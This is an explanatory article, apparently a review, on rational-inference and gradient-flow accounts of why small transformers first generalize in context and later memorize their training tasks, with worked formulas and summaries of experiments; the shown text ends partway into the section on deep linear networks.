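# Top-down and bottom-up explanations of how neural networks change during training

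## What is being explained, and at which level

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets those numbers. During training, the network's behaviour can change in kind instead of just improving steadily. For example, a network may begin to solve problems that were not in its training data and then, much later, revert to answers that work only for the problems that were. Top-down explanations of such changes start from the data and the goal of training, and identify which solution a good learner would favour at each point, without examining the inside of the network. Bottom-up explanations start from the adjustable numbers, and either derive how they change or identify which parts of the network produce the behaviour.

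### Networks and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*. Each one sets how strongly one unit influences another. The language models behind chatbots have billions of weights (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*), and nobody can tell what such a model will do by reading through them.

The *loss* is a single number that measures how bad a network's outputs on the training data are. For a network that predicts quantities, it is usually the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of training examples, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure uses only the training data, so success on other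 problems is a by-product. A run can last hundreds of thousands of steps or tens of millions. Along the way, researchers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, and can test each one as if training had stopped there.

Most of the networks discussed here are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, such as pieces of words, images, or numbers, and represents each as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists using two kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It scores how well each earlier item matches the current one, then adds in a blend of their contents weighted by those scores. An *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the numbers at each position separately, so information from earlier in the input can reach the current position only through attention.

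### Marr's levels and rational analysis

The vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known account of how one system can have several explanations, each complete in its own terms. Marr (1982) illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. An explanation at the *computational* level states what the machine does and why. The register adds prices because only addition meets shoppers' expectations. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should come to zero. These conditions mathematically define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be the wrong machine, however well it was built.

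The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine adds, including the notation it uses for numbers and the procedure it follows. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a computer made from a wooden construction toy that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. He held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, and that some facts belong to only one level. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb, for example, comes mainly from the eye's machinery, and a theory of what vision is for would not predict it.

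Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, but his readers often drop the "why". *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) argues that the "why" lies in the system's surroundings. Its example is a group of brain cells that takes in eye velocity and outputs eye position. The cells compute an integral because position is the integral of velocity. For a neural network, the surroundings are the training data and the loss. Ku and colleagues consider this a good place to start, since people wrote the training objective and understand it far better than they understand the weights. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, which suggests that it should do better when the right answer is a common string. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was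 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, a less common number.

Psychologists call that style of prediction *rational analysis*, which John R. Anderson developed around 1990. The researcher states the system's goal, models the environment in which it operates, makes as few assumptions as possible about the system's computational limits, and derives the best behaviour under those conditions. The researcher then compares this with real behaviour and revises the analysis if the two disagree. Anderson (1991) writes in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions come from "the statistical structure of the environment and not the assumed structure of the mind". For instance, a rational analysis of memory starts from how often people need a given fact again, and derives how available that fact should be.

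Bechtel and Shagrir note that Marr wanted to identify the function a system actually computes, while modellers in Anderson's tradition describe the function it *should* compute and assume that the system comes close. How much such a model explains when it fits is disputed.

### From the finished system to its training

Marr's levels describe a machine as it stands, such as a cash register, which does not learn. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) remark in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* that researchers mostly used the levels to reverse-engineer the behaviour of living things. Explaining a change during training means applying them to the process that produces the machine rather than to the machine itself.

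Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the original scheme with Marr, came to regard the absence of learning as a "surprising omission". In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he proposed adding a level for learning above the computational one. The paper also includes an alternative preferred by his colleague Keith Nishihara, in which learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, just as vision does. Nishihara's version suits neural networks better because it applies all three levels to learning as well as to the ability being learned, instead of adding a single level for learning.

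| Level | Asked of a trained network | Asked of its training |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the network solve, and what would the best solution be? | Given the data so far, which solution should a learner favour, and why does that change? |
| Algorithmic | What representations and procedure does it use? | By what rule do the weights move, and where does the rule take them? |
| Implementation | Which weights and units carry the procedure out? | Which parts of the network form, grow or fade, and when? |

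The question of why the behaviour changes belongs in the top row of the right-hand column, and the question of how the weights carry out the change belongs in the rows below it. Suppose a shop's register starts to charge half price for every third item. The explanation could be that the shop has begun a promotion, or that a technician has installed a new chip. Both explanations can be true, and knowing one does not tell you the other.

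People choose a neural network's learning rule and can write it in one line, whereas the brain's learning rule is unknown. Even so, they cannot easily foresee what the rule will do to thousands or billions of weights that all affect each other. Bottom-up work on training has approached this problem in two ways. One treats gradient descent as a set of differential equations for the weights (*gradient flow*) and solves them, usually for a network simple enough to allow it. The other searches checkpoints from real training runs for *circuits*, sets of connected components that together do an identifiable job, and follows them as training continues. Solving the equations gives a derivation, but for a simplified network. Circuit studies examine networks that people actually trained, though finding a circuit does not by itself explain why gradient descent built it. *In-Context Learning Strategies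 Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these two approaches as the bottom-up complement to its own, which it calls top-down.

### Two ideal predictors

Much of the work on both sides uses *in-context learning* as a test case. This is the use of examples in the input to solve a task, with no change to the weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, can often supply the fourth translation. *In-weights learning* is answering from information stored in the weights during training. Small transformers can do either, and experimenters can design data to determine which one a network is using.

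It is easier to say what a network has learned if we know what perfect learning would look like, and there are two candidates, depending on what the learner assumes. The simplest setting that Wurgaft and colleagues use is the classic probability problem of drawing balls from urns. Each training sequence consists of draws with replacement from one urn, and the network has to predict the next colour. An urn is a "task", and the number of different urns in the training data is the *task diversity*, $D$.

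Take $D = 2$. One urn holds 90% red balls, the other 20%, and the first two draws are both red. The *memorizing predictor* assumes that every sequence comes from one of the urns in the training data. Two reds have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the second, so the first urn gets 0.81/0.85, or about 95%, of the belief. The chance of a third red is then

$$\frac{0.81}{0.85}\times 0.9 + \frac{0.04}{0.85}\times 0.2 \approx 0.87.$$

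The *generalizing predictor* instead assumes that every proportion of red in the urn is equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, the best estimate is red's share after adding one to the count of each colour. Two reds and none of the other colour become three and one, which gives 3/4, or 0.75.

In general, both predictors average over tasks, weighting each task by how well it accounts for the sequence so far:

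$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{task}\mid\text{context})\; p(\text{next}\mid\text{task}).$$

The memorizing predictor sums over the $D$ training tasks, while the generalizing predictor integrates over the whole distribution those tasks came from.

The memorizing predictor is more accurate on training data. When sequences come from the two urns, a third red follows two reds 87% of the time, so the generalizing predictor's 0.75 is too low. The generalizing predictor is more accurate on a new urn that is half red. After many draws, its probability of red approaches 0.5, while the memorizing predictor settles on the 20% urn, the better fit of its two options, and keeps giving red a probability of about 0.2. The difference between the predictors also depends on $D$. With thousands of training urns spread over all proportions, the sum is close to the integral and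 the two predictors give nearly the same probabilities.

In the urn example, the memorizing predictor still uses the context, because it uses the draws to identify which familiar urn it faces. In some settings, though, such as image classification, memorizing amounts to pure in-weights learning, in which the weights store an item's label and the context adds nothing.

### The task-diversity threshold

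*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression tasks. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers, drawn from a normal distribution. The network receives up to 16 pairs of an input $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and must predict each target from the pairs before it. The training data use a fixed set of $D$ hidden vectors ($M$ in the paper) with new inputs and noise every time, so only the tasks repeat.

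Both ideal predictors have exact formulas here. The memorizing predictor averages the $D$ training vectors, giving each a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared error on the pairs so far. The generalizing predictor is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that fits a line to the examples while holding the coefficients small:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

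where $X$ and $y$ collect the earlier inputs and targets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The formula contains no training task at all, which is why it works on new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, close to ideal on those tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks $D$ rose, the network's error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, well before the memorizing predictor's own error came down. Short training could also explain this, since a network with more tasks to memorize has had less practice on each. Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the tasks fixed and gave the network more sequences per task, which should favour memorizing. With 16,384 tasks ($2^{14}$), the extra data did favour memorizing and moved the network away from ridge regression. With 32,768 ($2^{15}$), it moved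 the network closer to ridge regression, although a memorizing solution would have had a lower training loss. The *task-diversity threshold* for this network therefore lies between those two numbers. For a smaller, four-layer network, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096.

The researchers built a memorizing predictor that replaced each training vector with a cloud of nearby vectors, and they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this predictor, which also rules out the explanation that it was merely storing a blurred version of a training list too long to store exactly.

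In their smaller network, predictions below the threshold first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, the predictions came closest to ridge regression later in training, after a number of steps that grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$. Above the threshold, they kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even in runs of two million steps. It is less certain that this would continue indefinitely, because Wurgaft and colleagues found in their urn setting that networks trained on many tasks still moved towards memorizing, though very slowly, and the cause of the threshold is still disputed.

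### Transience

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found the same rise and fall in a setting where memorizing has no obvious advantage. Their transformer received eight labeled images of handwritten characters and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could always answer correctly by finding a match and copying its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so memorizing all 1,600 labels worked equally well.

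Two tests separate the strategies. In the test of in-context learning, the context shows two characters whose labels are randomly reassigned to 0 or 1. Labels stored in the weights are then useless, so the network can beat 50% accuracy only by copying from the context. In the test of in-weights learning, the characters keep their usual labels, but no image in the context matches the query.

The networks first learned to copy from the context. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. The new experiments ran for up to 50 million steps. Making the networks deeper did not make the ability last longer, but training on more characters, or on a moderately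 uneven mix of common and rare ones, delayed its disappearance. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the ability from disappearing, at least for as long as the experiments lasted.

The penalty helped when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the MLP layers or only to the part of the network that processes the images, but not when they applied it only to attention. Earlier work had located stored information in MLP layers, so this result is consistent with memorized labels competing with copying and displacing it. The evidence is indirect, comes from two runs per condition, and bears more on how the ability fades than on why it should.

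A lack of room to memorize can't explain why these networks generalize first, because they later memorize with the same number of weights. Inaccuracy early in training doesn't explain it either, since there are countless inaccurate solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network reaches the one that matches the process behind the tasks, which the loss never specifically rewards, and then loses it. Their answer treats training as a weighing of the two predictors against each other. Singh and colleagues conjectured only about why networks end up memorizing. Attention never matches items perfectly, so a network that copies can label every image correctly and still be slightly less confident than one that has memorized the labels, and the loss penalizes the difference. That would explain memorizing in the long run, but it makes it more puzzling that copying comes first.

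## Training explained as rational inference

A careful statistician keeps to a simple explanation when there is little data, but accepts a complicated one if there is a lot of data and it predicts better. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this policy explains why some small transformers generalize first and memorize later. They turned the argument into a formula that calculates the network's predictions from the number of training steps and the number of training tasks, without using the weights.

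### Three settings and a common scale

The experiments cover three kinds of problem. For each, the researchers drew $D$ tasks at random from a broad distribution, kept them fixed, and trained a small transformer on sequences made from them. They repeated this for values of $D$ from 4 to 4,096, and most training runs lasted 100,000 steps.

*Balls and urns* is the earlier example with 8 to 16 colours instead of two. The generalizing predictor still adds one to every count, so if $n_k$ of the first $n$ balls had colour $k$, and there are $m$ colours, it gives colour $k$ a probability of $(n_k+1)/(n+m)$. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss when every mix of colours is equally likely beforehand.

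*Linear regression* follows Raventós and colleagues, with ridge regression as the generalizing predictor.

*Classification* resembles the handwritten-character task but is simpler. Each task is one item, a random list of numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The network receives a long series of labeled items, each slightly blurred by noise, and then a blurred copy of one of them without its label. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with the $D$ items from training and ignores the context. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the context and copies the labels of the close matches.

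To place a network $h$ between the generalizing predictor $G$ and the memorizing predictor $M$, the researchers measure how far apart their predictions are, and define the *relative distance* as

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The relative distance is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and the network is 0.2 from the generalizing one and 0.8 from the memorizing one, the relative distance is 0.2.

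The relative distance varies with training steps $N$ and task diversity $D$ in much the same way in all three settings. Networks trained on few tasks memorize almost from the start, those trained on many tasks generalize until the runs end, and those in between start near the generalizing predictor and later move over to the memorizing one.

The scale also bears on the finding of Raventós and colleagues that networks above the task-diversity threshold keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this too in regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, but the networks approached the memorizing predictor even faster, so the relative distance rose. A network can approach both predictors at once, so this is a different measurement and not a refutation of the earlier finding, although they present it as one. They expect these networks to turn away from ridge regression eventually,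 as networks with 64 tasks did, but they are extrapolating from runs of 100,000 steps.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Each ideal predictor is already an average over tasks, weighted by how well each task explains the sequence so far. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues adds a second average on top, this time over the two predictors:

$$h^{\text{pred}} = p(M\mid S)\,M + p(G\mid S)\,G,$$

where $S$ is all the training data so far. In the two-urn example, the memorizing predictor gave a third red ball a probability of 0.87 and the generalizing predictor gave it 0.75. If training has so far earned the memorizing predictor a weight of one quarter, the model's answer is 0.25 × 0.87 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.78.

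The remaining problem is to find the weights. An earlier method estimated a separate weight for every combination of $N$ and $D$, which would mean more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate them instead. The odds on the memorizing predictor are its odds before any data, multiplied by how much better it has predicted the data since. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

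$$\eta = \log\frac{p(M\mid S)}{p(G\mid S)} = \log\frac{p(S\mid M)}{p(S\mid G)} + \log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)}.$$

The middle term is the evidence. Let $\Delta L$ be the generalizing predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's. If the loss is a negative log-probability, each sequence adds $\Delta L$ to the log-odds on average, so for an ideal learner the evidence would total $N\,\Delta L$ after $N$ sequences.

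Neural networks learn less than that from each example, which is where the first assumption comes in. As training goes on, the loss tends to fall along a power law, $L(N) \approx L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$, with ever smaller gains per step. The researchers add up the excess loss over the whole run,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

and divide by what they take an ideal Bayesian learner to gain in a single update. The result is an effective number of samples, $N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, with all the constants swept into $\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, a million steps of training count as a thousand. This part of the derivation is loose. One of the quantities inside $\gamma$ is the predictor's own average loss, which differs between the two predictors and varies with $D$, yet the model treats $\gamma$ as a single constant.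 The formula therefore depends on its fit to real networks for most of its support.

The last term is the prior, and the second assumption is that it gives simpler predictors higher probability. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a predictor, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it. A standard prior from information theory gives each predictor a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. A predictor with a short program may still be hard for a transformer to implement, so the researchers add an adjustable exponent and use $2^{-K^{\beta}}$.

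No procedure can calculate $K$ exactly, so the researchers used compressed file size as a stand-in. They wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed the comments, added any tables of numbers it needs, compressed the bundle separately with four programs and kept the smallest result. The memorizing predictor's file grows with $D$ because it has to contain all $D$ tasks, while the generalizing predictor's file has no such list.

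Together, the two assumptions give

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta},$$

where $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ is shorthand for $\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$. The *sigmoid* function, $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, turns log-odds back into a weight between 0 and 1. The network's predictions should then be

$$h^{\text{pred}} = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G.$$

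The crossover comes when the evidence exactly cancels the complexity penalty. Setting $\eta = 0$ and solving for the number of steps gives

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

### Why the general solution comes first

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, $\Delta L = 0.01$ and the complexity term is 5. Before training, the odds in favour of the generalizing predictor are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The evidence for memorizing then grows with the square root of the number of steps.

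| Steps | Evidence | Log-odds $\eta$ | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 90,000 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 490,000 | 7 | 2 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 99% |

The crossover is at (5/0.01)² = 250,000 steps. Doubling the complexity term to 10 moves it to 1,000,000. More tasks also tend to bring the two predictors closer together. If $\Delta L$ fell to 0.005 as well, the crossover would be at 4,000,000 steps.

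The memorizing predictor has a small, steady advantage on the training data but a large fixed penalty for complexity. Early in training, the advantage has not had time to add up, so nearly all the weight goes to the simpler predictor, which also works on new tasks. Evidence for memorizing keeps accumulating while the penalty stays fixed, so memorizing eventually wins. With very few tasks, the list of tasks to memorize is short and the advantage is large, so the generalizing phase may be too brief to notice. With thousands of tasks, memorizing would take over only after the end of any practical run. On this account, the task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks above which this happens.

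This account explains why a network learns a solution with a higher training loss and later abandons it. It explains less well why that solution matches the true process behind the tasks, because Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two candidate solutions in advance. Always predicting the average would be simpler than either, and networks trained on the regression task do roughly that early in training. The model doesn't cover this phase, since it applies only once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. The researchers set the cut-off for that by rule of thumb.

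### How well the formula fits

For each configuration of context length, task size and network width, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to checkpoints from 11 training runs. They used 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ for fitting and held back the rest as a check. They did this for 72 such maps.

Averaged over the maps, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in linear regression (a mean $R^2$ of 0.97). Its mean agreement with the networks was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. These scores are high for a formula with only three adjustable numbers. It cannot be adjusted separately for each $D$, because the loss gap and the file sizes come from the predictors and not from the network.

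The weights that the formula gives to memorizing also correlate at 0.98 or 0.99 with the measured relative distances, which were not used in fitting. This is not a fully independent check, because if a network's predictions are a mixture of two others, its relative distance is automatically close to the mixing weight.

Removing either parameter made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the penalty on complexity was far too sharp, and without $\alpha$, memorization came much too fast. A textbook Bayesian learner that counted every bit and used every example fully would therefore be a poor model of these networks. The rational account needs both parameters to allow for the ways networks fall short of that ideal. Anderson's method permits such constraints, but here their sizes are fitted to the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

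The effect of network width illustrates what the parameters may mean. Networks with wider MLP layers memorized more readily, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially as width increased. The researchers suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. This is reasonable and fits the idea that a network with more capacity can store a long list more easily. But they estimated $\beta$ separately for each width, so the formula was fitted to the effect and did not predict it.

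### What it predicts

As a stronger test of the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues derived three consequences that were not built into it and checked them in the urn setting.

They expected the drift towards memorizing to slow as training goes on, and to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$. The networks' relative distances followed such curves closely, though the curves often had a ceiling below 1.

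The switch between predictors should also be abrupt, so that a small change in the number of tasks or steps near the boundary has a large effect on behaviour. The researchers report that the curvature of the relative distance was greatest there. But they calculated it from the S-shaped curves they had already fitted, and such curves always bend most around the middle, so this adds little to the previous result.

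The most informative prediction is that the time to transience, $N^{*}$, grows faster than in proportion to $D$. Testing it required training for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. The crossover times did grow faster than $D$, and the formula underestimated the last two.

Those runs needed a change to the training procedure because of the most serious deviation from the rational account. The formula predicts that a network trained for long enough will end up entirely at the memorizing predictor. With the usual constant *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move at each step, many networks levelled off before reaching it. Gradually shrinking the steps, known as *annealing*, brought them closer to the predicted path. The researchers draw what they call a "very rough parallel" with a classic result on random search, in which slow cooling makes the search more likely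 to end at the best solution. In linear regression, annealing worked when the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 500 steps, but failed when the rise took 5,000. Even where it worked, longer training could bring the plateau back. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, so it can't predict when a network will get stuck.

### The argument for looking only at the data

This approach is supported by its generality as well as its fit. Earlier explanations of transience relied on particular mechanisms, mainly the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. Copying is useful in the classification task but not in the urn task, where only the colour counts matter. The single-layer transformer used for the urn task never forms induction heads, yet it showed the same rise and fall. Unlike an explanation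 based on induction heads, one based on loss and complexity can cover both cases.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from this that, to understand how networks generalize, "it may be enough to observe the structure of the data" and to assume a nearly ideal learner that prefers simple solutions and learns less and less from each example. Raventós and colleagues had called the generalizing solution non-Bayesian because memorizing is optimal for the tasks in the training data. But with a prior that favours simplicity, generalizing becomes the Bayesian answer for a good part of training. On this view, it is more useful to ask which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian than whether it is Bayesian.

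The claim is broader than the tests that support it. The researchers acknowledge that their fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, although a generalizing network is interesting for what it does with new ones. Each of the three settings has only two serious candidates, both with known exact formulas. The researchers also leave open how gradient descent would carry out the trade-off.

They regard the link between file size and difficulty for a transformer as a crucial weakness, and their own results include a case where it clearly fails. In three classification maps with larger items and few tasks, the two predictors had almost the same loss on the training data and almost the same compressed size. The formula therefore did not strongly favour either, yet the networks clearly memorized. Storing a handful of items must be much easier for a transformer than copying from the context,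 even though the two programs are about equally long. The researchers multiplied the size of the copying program by five for these maps only, which removed most of the mismatch. They suggest that later work use measures of complexity tied to the network itself, such as the one that singular learning theory derives from the shape of the loss surface.

### Occam's razor in the training objective

The preference for simplicity in the formula is an assumption. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar preference from the training objective.

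Their argument goes through data compression. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit a series of observations using as few bits as possible, and that the receiver has the same learning procedure. Before each observation, both of them fit a model to everything so far. An observation to which the model gave probability $p$ then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. This scheme is called *prequential coding*, and the total cost for a dataset of $n$ observations is

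$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(d_{i+1}),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model fitted to the first $i$ observations. Take three red balls from an urn with two colours. The add-one rule gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so they cost 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, or 2 bits in total. A rule that copied the observed proportions exactly would be certain of red after the first ball. It would pay nothing for further reds, and an infinite amount for the first ball of the other colour. The scheme punishes models that fit the past too closely, because the bill always comes from the next observation.

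A transformer that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it has exactly this sum as its loss. The context corresponds to the data so far, and the network's internal state corresponds to the fitted model. The shortest possible description of a large dataset has two parts, one for the process that generated the data and one for the random variation in what that process produces. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training pushes the code length down towards this minimum, and so favours networks that infer accurate and simple models from the context.

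To test this, they trained the same kind of transformer in two ways. One version predicted new data points, as usual, and the other predicted points that had already appeared in its context, which rewards only fitting the past. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves, and a puzzle based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short contexts, the usual objective gave lower errors on unseen points, and its advantage was larger on the harder tasks. With long contexts, the two did equally well, as expected if simplicity matters mainly when data are scarce. When the researchers made the networks express their inferred models as polynomials, the version trained on past points used needlessly high powers to fit the noise.

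The pressure towards simplicity doesn't guarantee a good result. Given plenty of data, an ordinary network trained from scratch on a single Mastermind puzzle did better than the transformer that learned in context. The ranking of network designs also changed from task to task. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a rule that ignored the guess and reported how common each answer had been.

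Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as reaching a similar conclusion to theirs in a different way, but the two theories concern different things. Elmoznino and colleagues explain why the model that a network infers from one context should be simple. The formula for transience requires the network's whole strategy to be simple, including any list of tasks stored in its weights, and the next-item loss does not penalize that list. On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the shorter code. Elmoznino and colleagues recognize this gap. Their bound holds only after adding the complexity of the learner itself, and they rely on training across many datasets to keep that complexity low. With few datasets, the objective does not stop the learner from storing them all. Their theory therefore supports the general idea of a trade-off but does not supply the prior that makes the network generalize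 before it memorizes.

### Tests and extensions in 2026

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), from members of the same group, applies the trade-off to image classification with a better measure of complexity. In its theory, a learner with $N$ training examples picks the solution with the smallest total penalty, which is a fixed penalty for the length of the solution's description plus a penalty per example for its errors. The theory predicts a switch from a simple solution to a complex one when $N$ equals the difference in their fixed penalties divided by the difference in their penalties per example. This is the formula for $N^{*}$ with $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, except that $N$ counts training examples instead of training steps.

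They tested it on images of handwritten digits that networks had to sort into small and large. The digit's shape was a reliable clue, and in some datasets its colour was an easier but less reliable one. In others, the images carried small watermarks that predicted the answer very well, but only for a network that had memorized an arbitrary set of patterns. As the coloured datasets grew, networks moved from colour to shape. With watermarks, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and then switched to the watermarks, much as small transformers abandon a general method for a memorized list. Adding more watermark patterns delayed this switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

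Marty and colleagues measured a clue's complexity by training networks on that clue alone and adding up the extra loss before each network mastered it, rather than by compressing files. A clue therefore counts as complex if networks are slow to learn it. This avoids the mismatch between programs and transformers, but it makes complexity hard to separate from learning speed, which is a rival explanation of why networks generalize first. The theory also assumes that each solution uses a single clue, but real networks blended two clues around the switching point. Because the researchers trained a new network for each dataset size, the experiment doesn't show any one network changing its strategy.

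*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines a case with more than two predictors. Reddy also worked on the original formula. The training sequences come from *Markov chains*, random processes in which each item depends only on the one before it. A network can memorize or generalize, and either way it can use how often single items occur or how often one item follows another, which makes four predictors. At intermediate numbers of chains, the better of the two generalizing predictors appeared and later gave way to memorizing. The length of this generalizing phase grew roughly as $1/(D_2 - D)^2$, where $D$ is the number of chains (the paper writes $K$) and $D_2$ is a fixed value. Halving the distance to $D_2$ made the phase about four times as long.

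This growth is faster than proportional, as the formula for $N^{*}$ requires, but it suggests a different limit. In the formula, memorizing has some advantage for any finite number of tasks, so the crossover always happens eventually. Gibson and colleagues suggest that it never happens beyond $D_2$, because the network cannot encode that many chains reliably. The rational model has no such capacity limit, only a penalty that keeps rising. Distinguishing the two explanations would require runs close to $D_2$, where the waiting times are longest.

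The most direct challenge to measuring complexity by the length of a list comes from *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026). Using the regression task, they trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each time and changed only how the task vectors were distributed. A list of vectors drawn from a bell curve never matches the curve exactly. In some lists, they removed part or all of the mismatch in *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary list, the network generalized and then memorized. With 30% of the usual mismatch, it memorized later, and with none, it kept generalizing to the end of training.

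All the lists had the same length, and the ideal memorizing predictors differed only slightly in accuracy, so file size and loss would give little reason to expect such different timing. Turnbull and Simon explain the difference by treating the generalizing solution as an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They analysed a simpler learner, which combines fixed features and never develops new ones, and showed that it learns the memorizing solution in stages. It first learns the average task, then a term that depends only on the average and spread of the tasks. This term comes close to ridge regression when the context is long. The learner only later picks up the finer statistics that pull its predictions towards particular training tasks. More tasks help because a longer random list more closely matches the bell curve it was drawn from.

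In one demonstration, a network with fixed random features was trained on four tasks, chosen to spread equally in every direction. It generalized almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize the tasks after a billion samples, even though a list of four short vectors takes very little storage. Such networks are slow to memorize in any case, so the timing is weak evidence about transformers.

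## Training explained by gradient flow

The rational account assumes that networks prefer simple solutions, and it fits the strength of that preference to their behaviour. But people write the rule that updates the weights, so in principle they can work out what a network will learn first without assuming any preference. Researchers have solved the equations for some simplified networks. The solutions show long plateaus, sudden improvements, and simple behaviour before complex behaviour, none of which the researchers assumed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "learning mechanics" and compares such networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about harder cases.

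### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps:

$$y = W_2W_1x.$$

This network can't compute anything that the single matrix $W_2W_1$ couldn't, so the hidden layer looks pointless. It does change how the network learns, because gradient descent adjusts the two factors and not their product. If the steps are very small, and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, gradient descent on the squared error becomes

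$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(\Sigma - W_2W_1),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^{\top}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the correlation of every input with every target output, and $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The equations are hard to solve directly because the weights all affect each other. A standard method for splitting a matrix into independent parts, the *singular value decomposition*, makes them manageable:

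$$\Sigma = \sum_k s_k\,p_kq_k^{\top}.$$

Each term, or *mode*, links a pattern across the inputs ($q_k$) to a pattern across the outputs ($p_k$), and its size $s_k$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data. In a dataset about living things, a large mode might link the features that separate animals from plants to the properties that animals share. A smaller mode might do the same for birds and fish.

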